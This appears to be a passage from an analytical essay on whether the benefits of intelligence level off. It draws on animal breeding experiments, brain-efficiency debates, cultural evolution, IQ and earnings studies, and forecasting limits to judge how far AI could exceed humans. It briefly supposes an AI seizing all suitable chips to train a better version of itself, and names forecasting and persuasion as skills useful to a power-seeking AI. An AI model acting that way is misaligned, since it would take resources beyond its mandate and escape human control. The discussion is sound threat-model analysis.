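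The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test showed better learning. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013), the Uppsala team of Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in brain size and 11.9 per cent in the number of neurons. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, which tested seventh-generation females on a task where the rewarded choice kept switching, found no link between brain size and how the fish went about learning. The side effects were not all bad, since large-brained males had stronger sexual traits. The smaller guts seemed to confirm Aiello's hypothesis, but she said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies".

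Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, bred fruit flies for learning ability instead of brain size. In each generation they let the flies lay eggs on two fruit jellies, one made bitter with quinine. A few hours later they offered both jellies again without the quinine, and bred from the eggs laid on the jelly that had never been bitter. Flies that remembered the bad taste left more descendants. Within about 15 generations, the flies had become clearly better at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter. But when food was scarce, their larvae did worse in competition with another strain than the larvae of ordinary flies did.

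*Learning ability and longevity* found that flies bred for learning died younger. Flies from other populations, bred for long life, showed the reverse trade-off, learning almost 40 per cent less well when young.

Fast learning doesn't always have such large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps bred for fast learning with ordinary ones and found no difference in lifespan or number of offspring. The only sign of a drawback was that the fast learners gradually lost their advantage once the researchers stopped selecting for it.

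This is some of the best support for the evolutionary argument. If better learning had few biological drawbacks and was easy to breed for, yet wild wasps still didn't have it, it can't have helped them much. For some animals it may even be harmful. *The quick are the dead* found that wild pheasants survived longer if they were slow to reverse something they had learned. Perhaps a pheasant that gives up a reliable habit after one failure is worse off than one that keeps it.

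So the benefit of learning does level off for some animals, and quite early. This doesn't carry over directly to people, because a wasp has only a few things to learn and can't use a better memory to invent tools or learn what earlier generations discovered. The long growth of brains in the human line suggests that the benefit kept increasing for much longer in our ancestors.

### Why better attention can make things worse

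In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why we aren't smarter already, in a paper about drugs that are supposed to improve attention or memory. Scientists can give mice better memories by increasing the amount of one kind of receptor in the brain. Hills and Hertwig wanted to know why wild animals don't already have this change if such a small one is enough.

Part of their answer is that most mental traits have a best level, and going above it makes things worse. Take someone picking berries. Each bush yields less the longer they stay at it, and walking to the next one takes time *T*. If *F*(*t*) is the amount they have picked after time *t* at one bush, and all the bushes are alike, they do best by leaving at the time *t*\* when

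*F*′(*t*\*) = *F*(*t*\*) / (*t*\* + *T*)

The left side is the picker's current picking rate, and the right side is their average rate, including walking time. They should leave a bush when the current rate falls to the average. In Hills and Hertwig's example, switching bushes takes five seconds and *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), so the best time to leave is after about 2.9 seconds. A drug that kept the picker focused on each bush for ten seconds would cut the harvest by more than a third.

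In some drug trials, only people who started with lower ability benefited. In one that Hills and Hertwig cite, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped people who were weak at a word-association task but made strong performers worse.

Hills and Hertwig also argue that improving one ability can damage another. They describe a man named Shereshevskii, whom the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied and whose memory seemed to have no limit. He was bad at recognising faces because he noticed and remembered every change of expression. In Hills and Hertwig's view, evolution tends to stop where a small gain in one trait would cause a larger loss in another. They think such enhancements are extremely unlikely to produce a mind with better abilities across the board, though they don't conclude that human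 minds are perfect.

This is convincing about attention but much less so about intelligence. The berry-picker on the drug is more persistent, not smarter. A smarter picker would judge better when to leave, and would pick more. The idea that abilities mostly trade off against each other also has a problem, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. *There are no free lunches* makes this point against the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who compares mental abilities to sliders that pull one another down. It adds that a machine could switch between modes of thinking as the task required. A program can turn off its memory when the task calls for it, which Shereshevskii couldn't do when he met someone.

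### When engineers can improve on evolution

Bostrom and Sandberg turned the same question into a practical test. Before trying to enhance a human trait, they say, we should ask why people haven't already evolved to be that way. If nobody can think of a good reason, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of reason, and all three seem to apply to machines.

The trade-offs that limited our ancestors' brains have changed. Hunter-gatherers often went hungry and had no caesarean sections, so a brain that needed too much energy or was too large for them might suit people now. For a machine, the change is far greater. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 20-watt brain for a year would cost about 18 dollars, and a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Birth doesn't limit a machine's size. Training takes a long time, as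 human childhood does, but once developers have trained one system, they can copy it as often as they like.

Another acceptable reason is that our goals differ from evolution's. Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, but people want other things too. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of greater mathematical ability, which might be good for a person even if it never led to an extra child. AI developers also have a different goal from evolution's, since they keep the systems that solve problems best. Our brains also have to run a body, find a mate and keep up with the politics of a small group, none of which a program that proves theorems has to do.

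The last kind of reason is that evolution had no way to make some materials that a smarter mind might use. Genes make proteins, and proteins work in water with fairly weak chemical forces, which is why no animal has titanium bones. Bostrom and Sandberg say that evolution probably couldn't make high-performance silicon chips for the same reason. This matters a great deal for thinking because signals in a computer's wires travel more than a million times as fast as signals in nerves.

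Passing the test means only that evolution's failure to do something is no longer a reason to expect engineers to fail, but they might still fail for other reasons. The test, which Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) updated in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, is about modifying people who already function well. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to a mediocre mechanic modifying a car he could never have designed. Building a mind from nothing is closer to designing the car. Machines also need things that brains don't, such as chips and training data, and the cost of these might rise just as steeply.

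The test also mainly concerns the drawbacks of greater intelligence. But if our ancestors gained little from being smarter because the weather and the movements of animals were hard to predict, that part of the evolutionary argument carries over to AI, since a machine has to deal with the same weather. How much it matters depends on how closely the modern world resembles the savannah. A forager who was brilliant at mathematics could do little with it, while today the same person could design a drug or a weapon.

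### Other reasons why it might have stopped

The argument assumes that selection had enough time. Estimates of how long people have had language often fall between 50,000 and 150,000 years, or roughly 2,000 to 5,000 generations. That is plenty of time for selection to change how common existing gene variants are, since the guppies changed measurably in two generations. But it is a short time to evolve a new kind of brain, which may need many new mutations to appear one after another.

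Harmful mutations slow the evolution of intelligence further. A mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent fewer children typically stays in the population for about 100 generations before selection removes it, and new ones keep appearing. Everyone therefore carries many slightly harmful mutations, some of which probably affect the brain. A person with none might be smarter than anyone who has ever lived, without any change to the brain's basic design.

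Human intelligence may still be rising. Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues (2024) analysed DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the last 14,000 years, along with 6,510 living people. They looked for gene variants that had become steadily more or less common in ways that migration and chance couldn't easily explain, and found 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably acted. Variants now associated with higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and higher household income had become more common.

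This is evidence against the third premise, but not strong evidence. Nobody went to school 9,000 years ago, and Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear which traits were useful then. The variants may have spread because they affected health or patience. Scores based on such variants explain only about 12 to 16 per cent of the differences in schooling among people of European descent, predict differences between siblings less well, and work poorly in other populations. The direction of selection can also change. Augustine Kong and colleagues found in 2017 that the genetic score for education had fallen slightly among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because people with higher scores had fewer children.

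Another explanation is that the individual bears the burden of intelligence while the group shares the benefit. Suppose a smarter hunter brings home an extra 1,000 kilocalories a day and shares them equally among a band of 25 people. The hunter keeps 40, which is just enough to supply the extra energy needed by a brain that is 10 per cent larger. The band is much better off, but the hunter gains no reproductive advantage. Similarly, someone who invents a better fish trap can't stop the neighbours from copying it. *There are no free lunches* adds that in a community it may be more advantageous to be likeable and live off other people's intelligence.

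Rivalry within the group has the opposite effect. A person who is slightly better at forming alliances may get more food and mates at others' expense, even if the group gains nothing, so selection could make everyone smarter than is good for the group. It is hard to know which effect was larger. But if people captured only a small part of what their intelligence produced, selection for more intelligence would have stopped well before the total benefit levelled off. A company can keep much more of what its AI produces, and an AI working for itself might keep nearly all of it.

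Evolution also works by small changes, each of which has to be useful or at least harmless, so it can't reach a better design if the steps towards it are harmful. Bostrom and Sandberg give the appendix as an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so selection keeps it from shrinking, whereas an engineer could remove it in one step. There may be much better ways to organise a brain that no series of small improvements would reach, though nobody can confidently identify one.

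### Is the brain already close to its physical limits?

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the AI engineer Jacob Cannell argues that evolution has already brought the brain close to the best that physics allows for a computer of its kind. If he is right, developers will have used up most of the possible hardware improvements by the time they match the brain, so it will be hard to build AI that far surpasses it soon afterwards.

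Yudkowsky had written that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum, which is about 0.02 electronvolts per erased bit. Cannell replies that no useful computer can work at this level, because random heat would flip its switches about half the time. He estimates that a reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt. Sending a bit along a wire also takes energy, and the brain is mostly wiring. The brain also has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each does a kind of multiplication that he thinks needs about 100,000 charged particles at high precision. He estimates a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the wiring and about the same for the synapses. The brain uses about 10 watts by his estimate, so it would be within a factor of ten or so of the limit.

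He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a computer chip's clock. A brain that ran as fast as a chip would use about 10 megawatts, and in a skull-sized space it would get hotter than the surface of the sun.

The blogger DaemonicSigil objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that these are limits of engineering, and that the laws of thermodynamics allow computation with much less energy. A computer could in principle recover most of the energy it uses to store a bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard disk drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Multiplication also doesn't have to work the way synapses do it. Cannell estimates that one 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, while DaemonicSigil calculates that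 a digital one could take less than 0.32 electronvolts.

Cannell conceded in the comments on that post that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation", but he still thinks computers that recover their energy may never be practical. The two therefore mostly agree on the physics. The brain is probably quite efficient for something built from slow, warm, wet parts, and better kinds of computer are possible in principle, though nobody knows how soon anyone could build one.

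Besides his argument about hardware, Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that evolution has already searched very widely for good ways to think, and repeatedly found similar solutions in separate lineages. Human researchers then arrived at much the same solution, neural networks. He concludes that a dramatically better method is unlikely to turn up suddenly. The success of neural networks supports him. The repeated discoveries are weaker evidence than they seem, because primates, whales and elephants, his main examples of large brains, are all mammals. They inherited the same basic brain, and their brains are all made of cells, so their similarity can't tell us much about what is possible in silicon.

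Even if Cannell is right about both hardware and software, his limit, like Chollet's, applies to efficiency and not to the total. One participant in the discussion with DaemonicSigil replied that "you just make more GPUs", the chips that run most AI. Cannell answered that this takes time. He calculated in 2023 that fewer than a million suitable high-end chips existed, so even an AI that seized all of them might need a week or more to train a better version of itself. Chipmakers have since produced many times that number, so the bound is now much looser. Cannell was disputing the idea that a single AI could leap from human level to vastly beyond it within days. He wasn't arguing that AI would stop near human level, and he expected it to transform the world by around the middle of the century.

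## Do smarter species and smarter people achieve proportionally more?

Brains may have stopped growing because the drawbacks of intelligence grew or because its benefits shrank, and we can't tell which from the point where growth stopped. The achievements of smarter animals and smarter people are more direct evidence about the benefits. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans seem to have far more than four times as much control over the world. There are eight billion humans, some of whom have walked on the moon, and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on what humans do to their forests.

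In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives this history as one of his main reasons for expecting that AI could improve itself very fast. But he says the factor of four "tells us very little", because most of the difference between the two brains probably lies in how they work. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an ape's brain had been enough, our ancestors would have reached human intelligence much sooner.

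Yudkowsky argues from the pace of human evolution. *Australopithecus*, an ancestor that walked upright but had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, appeared about four million years ago, *Homo erectus* about two million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago. If each step up in intelligence took ten times as much evolution as the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to us should have taken about 20 million years, but it took less than two million. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Nobody knows whether the two steps were equally large, and he thinks the pressure to be smart probably grew along the way, which could hide some diminishing returns.

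Yudkowsky also argues from the body's energy budget. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were of little benefit, the brain should shrink to save energy. But our ancestors' brains grew while they were becoming more efficient. Yudkowsky concludes that both extra brain tissue and extra thinking must still have been bringing substantial benefits. This is a good argument, though a richer diet could also have enlarged the brain by making energy easier to get, even if extra thinking was no more useful than before.

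The argument covers only the period when brains were growing. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so Yudkowsky accepts that selection for brain size has not been strong in recent times, and that the benefit of larger brains for survival and reproduction may have levelled off sharply. But that benefit is different from power over the world. Even the mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of an extremely intelligent person, had only one child.

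Human evolution is evidence against the idea that every modest gain in intelligence needs many times more hardware, since getting from *Australopithecus* to modern humans didn't take a brain a hundred times larger. But we can't use it to work out how fast agency grows with compute, because the brain's methods improved too. Its effective compute therefore grew by much more than four times, and nobody knows how much more.

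### Brains or culture?

Unlike chimpanzees, humans also talk, write and live in large connected populations, so each generation starts with what earlier ones worked out. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that it explains most of our success and that people are not very capable without it.

The timing of human progress supports him. People with brains about as large as ours were living in Morocco roughly 300,000 years ago, but for about 96 per cent of the time since, everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and writing a little over 5,000 years ago. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and people landed on the moon 257 years later. Brains can't have improved much in those ten generations, so nearly all of that progress had other causes.

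Climate may explain part of the long wait. The last ice age was cold and unstable, and people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of its end. The shape of the brain also kept changing until perhaps 35,000 years ago, so the earliest *Homo sapiens* may not have thought quite as we do. Neither climate nor brain shape helps to explain the progress since 1712.

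In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others and understanding what others wanted. An adult human would have beaten the chimpanzees at everything, but adults have had many years to learn from other people.

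Henrich put the argument into a formula in 2004. Suppose everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but the results vary, with a spread of β, so in a large group somebody will probably end up better than the original. Under Henrich's assumptions, the group's skill changes in each generation by

change = β × (0.577 + ln *N*) − α

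With α = 9 and β = 1, an isolated group of 4,000 people loses about 0.13 units of skill per generation, while a group of 40,000 gains about 2.2. Henrich used the model to explain why the few thousand people living in Tasmania had much simpler tools than people on the Australian mainland. Rising seas had cut the island off more than 10,000 years ago. Other anthropologists dispute his explanation.

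In the formula, making the group ten times larger adds 2.3 units per generation, whatever its starting size. Making everyone a better learner, so that α falls from 9 to 6.7, adds just as much. So individual intelligence matters a lot even in a model designed to show the power of culture.

Larger groups seem to have more technology, but not in proportion to their size. In a 2010 study, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool. Among hunter-gatherers, Mark Collard and colleagues found that the environment predicted the variety of tools better than population did.

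Yudkowsky takes seriously the cultural explanation, which says that our ancestors gained most of their power by crossing the threshold at which knowledge starts to accumulate. If that is right, a machine can't gain the same power again by crossing the same threshold. He replies that culture needs brains that can use it. He thinks chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from mind to mind would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that humans are far past the threshold, since we can't copy a complete skill from one head to another. He suggests that the printing press would have made less difference if speech and writing had already brought most of the gain.

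The contributions of brains and culture are hard to separate because each multiplies the value of the other. A chimpanzee cannot learn from a library, and a clever person who grows up without a library will not invent the steam engine. But the speed of progress since 1712 shows that control over the world can grow enormously while individual intelligence stays almost the same.

### One machine or a million

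If better brains explain most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, a single machine as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees should gain a comparable advantage by itself. It would be in a weaker position if culture explains most of the gap. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, among people whose ancestors had lived there for thousands of years. They ate a local plant, nardoo, but probably hadn't learned to prepare it safely, and a few lessons would have helped them much more than greater intelligence.

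AI models start out knowing more than Burke and Wills did, because they learn from a large part of what people have written. But they would still lack the know-how that nobody wrote down, and a single machine would also lack the millions of specialists who keep a modern economy running. If the cultural explanation is right, one very smart machine might make discoveries faster than any human scientist and still be unable to do much without human help.

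For a society of machines, though, the cultural explanation is the more alarming one. Software can make exact copies of what it has learned, which would bring α down to zero. In Henrich's formula, with β still at 1, ten such machines would gain about 2.9 units per generation, more than 40,000 of his human learners would gain, and a generation of machines could be much shorter than 25 years. This is only an illustration, because improvement in the model comes from lucky variations in copying. Exact copies don't have these, so the machines would need to find new ideas by experiment. The model also assumes that progress gets no harder as skill increases.

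Yudkowsky gives an example in which better sharing doesn't make up for having far fewer members. Suppose a civilisation's power depends on how much thinking its members can add together. A thousand beings that each share 1 per cent of their thinking have the equivalent of ten minds, which beats any number of beings that share nothing. But a thousand machines that share perfectly have only a thousand minds' worth, and lose to a hundred million beings that share 1 per cent, who have a million. The machines would have to become more numerous, or much smarter, to win.

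Adding members to a group also helps less when the group combines their thinking badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote. Yudkowsky thinks machines would combine their efforts better than people do. That is plausible for copies of one program, but it depends on somebody finding a good way to organise them.

### Do higher scores go with greater achievement?

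Studies of people avoid some of this difficulty, because people in the same country at the same time share most of their culture. If those with higher ability achieve more, that shared culture can't explain the difference.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed very able American children since the 1970s. Such children all score near the top of ordinary school tests, so the researchers tested them by the age of 13 with the SAT, a university admission test for students finishing school. In *Intellectual Precocity*, the study's directors, Lubinski and Benbow (2021), divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent for ability, into four groups by score and compared their lives more than 25 years later. The top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5 per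 cent. The pattern was similar among people with the same level of education from universities of similar standing. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering.

The effect of ability at the very top is less clear. Among 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university about three decades later, and 15 per cent had a patent. In a similar group of 259 at Duke University, the figures were 4.3 and 9 per cent. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed two older groups from the top 1 per cent, and 4.1 per cent of them had tenure at a major research university. So tenure was between about as common and almost twice as common among people whose ability was a hundred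 times rarer. This comparison probably understates their advantage, since the older groups had about ten more years to get tenure, but achievement still didn't rise anything like a hundredfold.

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested whether a curve described the link between ability in youth and later outcomes better than a straight line. They used four representative surveys that together followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. On average, the curve explained only an extra 0.1 per cent of the differences in outcomes between people. They found no level beyond which higher ability stopped helping, and no sign that it did harm. The straight line explained between 0.2 and 26 per cent of the differences, depending on the outcome, so for many outcomes other things mattered far more.

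A general-population sample of 48,558 people includes only about five from the top 1 in 10,000, so these surveys can't show much about extreme ability. The research on precocious children partly fills that gap.

Some psychologists have suggested that creativity is an exception because intelligence stops helping above a certain level. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, find little consistent evidence for this. But they cite a correlation of only 0.16 between test scores and creative achievement, which means that scores account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in achievement. People who had below-average ability as children are unlikely to reach high creative achievement, but people with high ability often don't reach it either.

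The evidence for a minimum level of ability is better. *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* reports that, in student records from an American university, nobody who scored below about 600 out of 800 on the SAT mathematics test averaged above 3.5 out of 4 in physics and mathematics. This resembles the hard task in the logistic model, where extra ability adds almost nothing until it is close to the task's difficulty. If many valuable tasks are too hard for any human, studies of humans would miss the whole benefit of being able to do them.

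### Sweden's top earners

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Sweden, where almost all young men used to take a military aptitude test. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the scores of 59,000 men with their later wages. Men who earned more had higher scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability stayed at one standard deviation above the mean (roughly an IQ of 115), and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability.

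Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able people were at each level of income, but the question about AI is how much is achieved at each level of ability. The answers can be very different when luck is important, so the study doesn't show that being smarter stops helping people earn more above an IQ of about 115.

Suppose a country has 100 brilliant people and 10,000 fairly bright ones. Half of the brilliant people reach a good income, but only a tenth of the others do, so there are 50 brilliant good earners and 1,000 fairly bright ones. One in ten of these good earners then becomes rich, purely by luck, which makes 5 brilliant rich people and 100 fairly bright ones. Brilliant people are just under 5 per cent of both the good earners and the rich, so average ability stops rising with income once people earn well. Yet a brilliant person is five times as likely as a fairly bright one to become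 rich.

In 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed with a mathematical model that if early luck also makes later success more likely, people at the very top can even be less able on average than those just below them. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains that moderately able people are so much more common that the lucky ones among them outnumber the few who are extremely able. Keuschnigg and colleagues explain their Swedish results similarly, writing that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

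The plateau may not exist outside Sweden. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), a first draft by an economist at Aalto University, repeats the analysis for 336,000 Finnish men. The Finnish curve nearly matches the Swedish one up to the top tenth of earners, then gets steeper instead of flattening. On average, men in the top 1 per cent of earners scored at the 80th percentile in the aptitude test, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö couldn't explain the difference between the countries. One possibility is that owners of successful businesses more often take their income as capital gains in Sweden, which don't count as earnings, but he had no evidence of this.

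Terviö also started with men's ability and looked at their later earnings. Average earnings rose with ability across the whole scale, and rose faster near the top. He cites a related Finnish study of patents, in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men who scored below the median.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

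The relationship between intelligence and achievement depends on which outcome is measured. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship*, which linked children's ability to their finances as adults, found that savings rose faster and faster with ability, while debt was highest among people of average ability. The curve for savings disappeared after the researchers adjusted for income. Results like these don't establish a single law of returns to intelligence.

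Earnings and university posts are also imperfect measures because people compete for them. If everyone became smarter overnight, universities wouldn't have more permanent jobs to give out. The studies therefore partly measure the advantage of being smarter than others, rather than what intelligence adds to the world. Earnings also understate what inventors contribute, because most of the benefit of an invention goes to other people. The competitive advantage is relevant to a possible conflict between AI and humanity, while the value of inventions is relevant to whether AI will cure diseases.

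Ability can also seem unimportant because the people in a study barely differ in it. Researchers call this range restriction. If a physics department admits only students with excellent mathematics scores, those scores will hardly predict who does best, even though nobody could pass without being good at mathematics. A test with too low a maximum has the same effect. The Swedish military marked ability on a nine-point scale, and in theory the top mark goes to everyone in the top 4 per cent, so the scale can't tell someone who is one in 25 from someone who is one in 10,000. (This probably isn't what caused the Swedish plateau, because Terviö got the same shape in Finland with the nine-point scale and with a much finer one.)

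Finally, IQ ranks people without measuring how much more intelligent one is than another. If psychologists scored running speed on the same bell curve, with an average of 100, the fastest of eight billion people would have a "speed quotient" of about 195, based on rank alone. Usain Bolt, who holds the 100-metre record, is less than twice as fast as a fit young man. A straight line between IQ and income therefore doesn't show that income rises in proportion to intelligence. Nor do returns necessarily diminish because people whose ability is a hundred times rarer are at most twice as likely to have tenure, since nobody knows how much more intelligent they are.

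### Beyond the human range

Nothing in these studies suggests that ability stops helping at any point in the human range. This counts against the strongest claim about levelling off, which is that the ceiling is near human level. If the ceiling were just above the smartest people, the benefits of extra ability would probably shrink noticeably as people got closer to it.

The lack of a plateau among people doesn't rule out a ceiling at higher levels of ability. Suppose ability had a proper unit and people ranged from 0 to 4. On one curve, achievement equals ability. On another, it equals 40 × (1 − e^(−ability/40)), which can never pass 40. At an ability of 4, the curves give 4 and about 3.8, a difference that would be very hard to detect in data about people's careers. At 40 they give 40 and about 25, and at 400 they give 400 and about 40.

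We can check an extrapolation from the human range in one case. Yudkowsky mentions a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, though he warns that childhood nutrition or disease may account for some of it. People's brains typically differ from the average by about 10 per cent, so a brain that is 10 per cent larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A chimpanzee's brain is a quarter of the size of ours, which is about 14 or 15 such steps down. The extrapolation gives a chimpanzee an IQ of about 35, but most people with that score can learn to talk and no chimpanzee can.

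Extrapolating from differences among humans to chimpanzees fails because all people have the same basic kind of brain, while a chimpanzee's works differently. An AI's design is even further from ours, so differences among humans are a poor guide to what it could do. The extrapolation underestimates the gap between humans and chimpanzees, but we can't tell from this one example whether it would also underestimate the gap between humans and AIs.

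## Can more intelligence predict events and persuade people much better than humans do?

Differences among people are a poor guide to what a machine could do, but we can now compare people and machines directly on some tasks, including forecasting geopolitical events. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at this or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills would be very useful to an AI seeking power.

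Scott Alexander, a blogger who generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others and had not found a decisive refutation. He thinks that if AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, the two may also be right about persuasion and research.

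### Errors that no forecaster can remove

Their argument depends on irreducible error, the part of a prediction error that remains however good the predictor, given the available information. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score. They take the probability they gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result, so lower scores are better. If the available information gives an event a chance of *q*, and a forecaster says *p*, the forecaster's expected score is

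(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the forecaster's own mistake, which skill can reduce to zero. The second is the irreducible error. If *q* is 30 per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent has an expected score of 0.25, a forecast of 40 per cent has 0.22, and a perfect forecast has 0.21. A forecaster who improves from 50 to 40 per cent removes three-quarters of the avoidable error, and even an infinitely intelligent machine could lower the expected score by only another 0.01.

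More information lowers this floor. Suppose a private poll would reveal that the chance is really either 10 or 50 per cent, with each equally likely. Someone who has seen the poll can expect a score of 0.17, better than the "perfect" 0.21. So a machine can beat the best human forecasters by reading far more than any person does, even if it reasons no better than they do.

Nobody can directly measure the limit on how well politics can be predicted, because each election happens only once. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on training language models to forecast, accepts that social events have such a limit but says that nobody yet knows where it is. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, sees no reason to assume that humans are particularly close to it.

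Sotala also describes a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and chess masters become experts, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly don't. One reason is that weather forecasters can practise the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right. People may therefore be bad at predicting politics partly because they get so little practice. Developers can give an AI this practice. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, they can show it only data from before a past event, let it make a forecast, then wipe its memory and try again with different instructions.

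### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Chaos limits prediction even where nothing happens by chance. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially, until the forecast is no better than a guess. If errors grow at a rate λ, a forecast stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. If a forecast starts with temperatures that are wrong by 0.1 °C and becomes useless once they are wrong by 3.2 °C, it lasts five doublings, or ten days. Each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the instruments would add about 20 days, so a forecast for a year ahead would need instruments more than 10⁵³ times as precise.

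More compute extends forecasts just as slowly. A simulation needs a finer grid to use finer measurements. Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions, along with the time step, takes 16 times as many operations. If this also halved the initial error, each tenfold increase in compute would add about 1.7 days to the forecast range. Weather forecasting has roughly followed this pattern. In 2015 Peter Bauer and colleagues estimated that forecasts had gained about one day of range per decade, while each decade's supercomputers were many times faster than the previous decade's.

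So far the returns diminish but have no ceiling, since enough precision would allow forecasts any distance ahead. In 1969 Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who discovered the "butterfly effect", argued that the atmosphere may impose a ceiling. Small features of the weather change faster than large ones. A puffy cloud may last less than an hour, while a storm system may last several days. A cloud-sized error therefore spreads quickly to features twice as large, and then more slowly to the next size up. Instruments that detect features half the size extend the forecast only by the short time an error takes to double from that smaller size.

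In the standard theory of turbulence, each time instruments halve the size of the smallest swirls they can measure, the forecast range grows by about 0.63 times as much as it did the time before. If the first halving adds 5 days, the next three add about 3.1, 2.0 and 1.2, and the total never passes 13.5 days, however good the instruments are. Lorenz estimated the real limit at a little over two weeks. His argument depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided between large and small swirls, and with a different division the range would have no limit.

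Machine-learned weather models have given researchers a new way to test how far ahead weather can be forecast. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of weather records. They adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts fitted the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. Vonich and Hakim concluded that good enough starting data would make forecasts possible far beyond two weeks.

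This experiment doesn't refute the two-week limit, for two reasons. First, the adjustments partly made up for flaws in GraphCast itself, since the same starting conditions cut the error of another learned model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 per cent. Second, Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that very small errors in Pangu-Weather don't grow as rapidly as they should. If GraphCast has the same fault, it would make the weather look more predictable than it is. The limit may still be wrong, but forecasters couldn't use this method to beat it, because the method requires knowing the later weather.

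### AI against the superforecasters

No such formula exists for politics, so the best evidence comes from contests. Superforecasters are people who did very well in forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues began in 2011. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found, in a study cited by Hindustan Times, that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. So ordinary forecasters are well below the limit, though superforecasters might be close to it.

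ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about the future, so no model can have read the answers during training. According to Epoch AI, a research group, these are either "dataset" questions, generated automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, or "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect.

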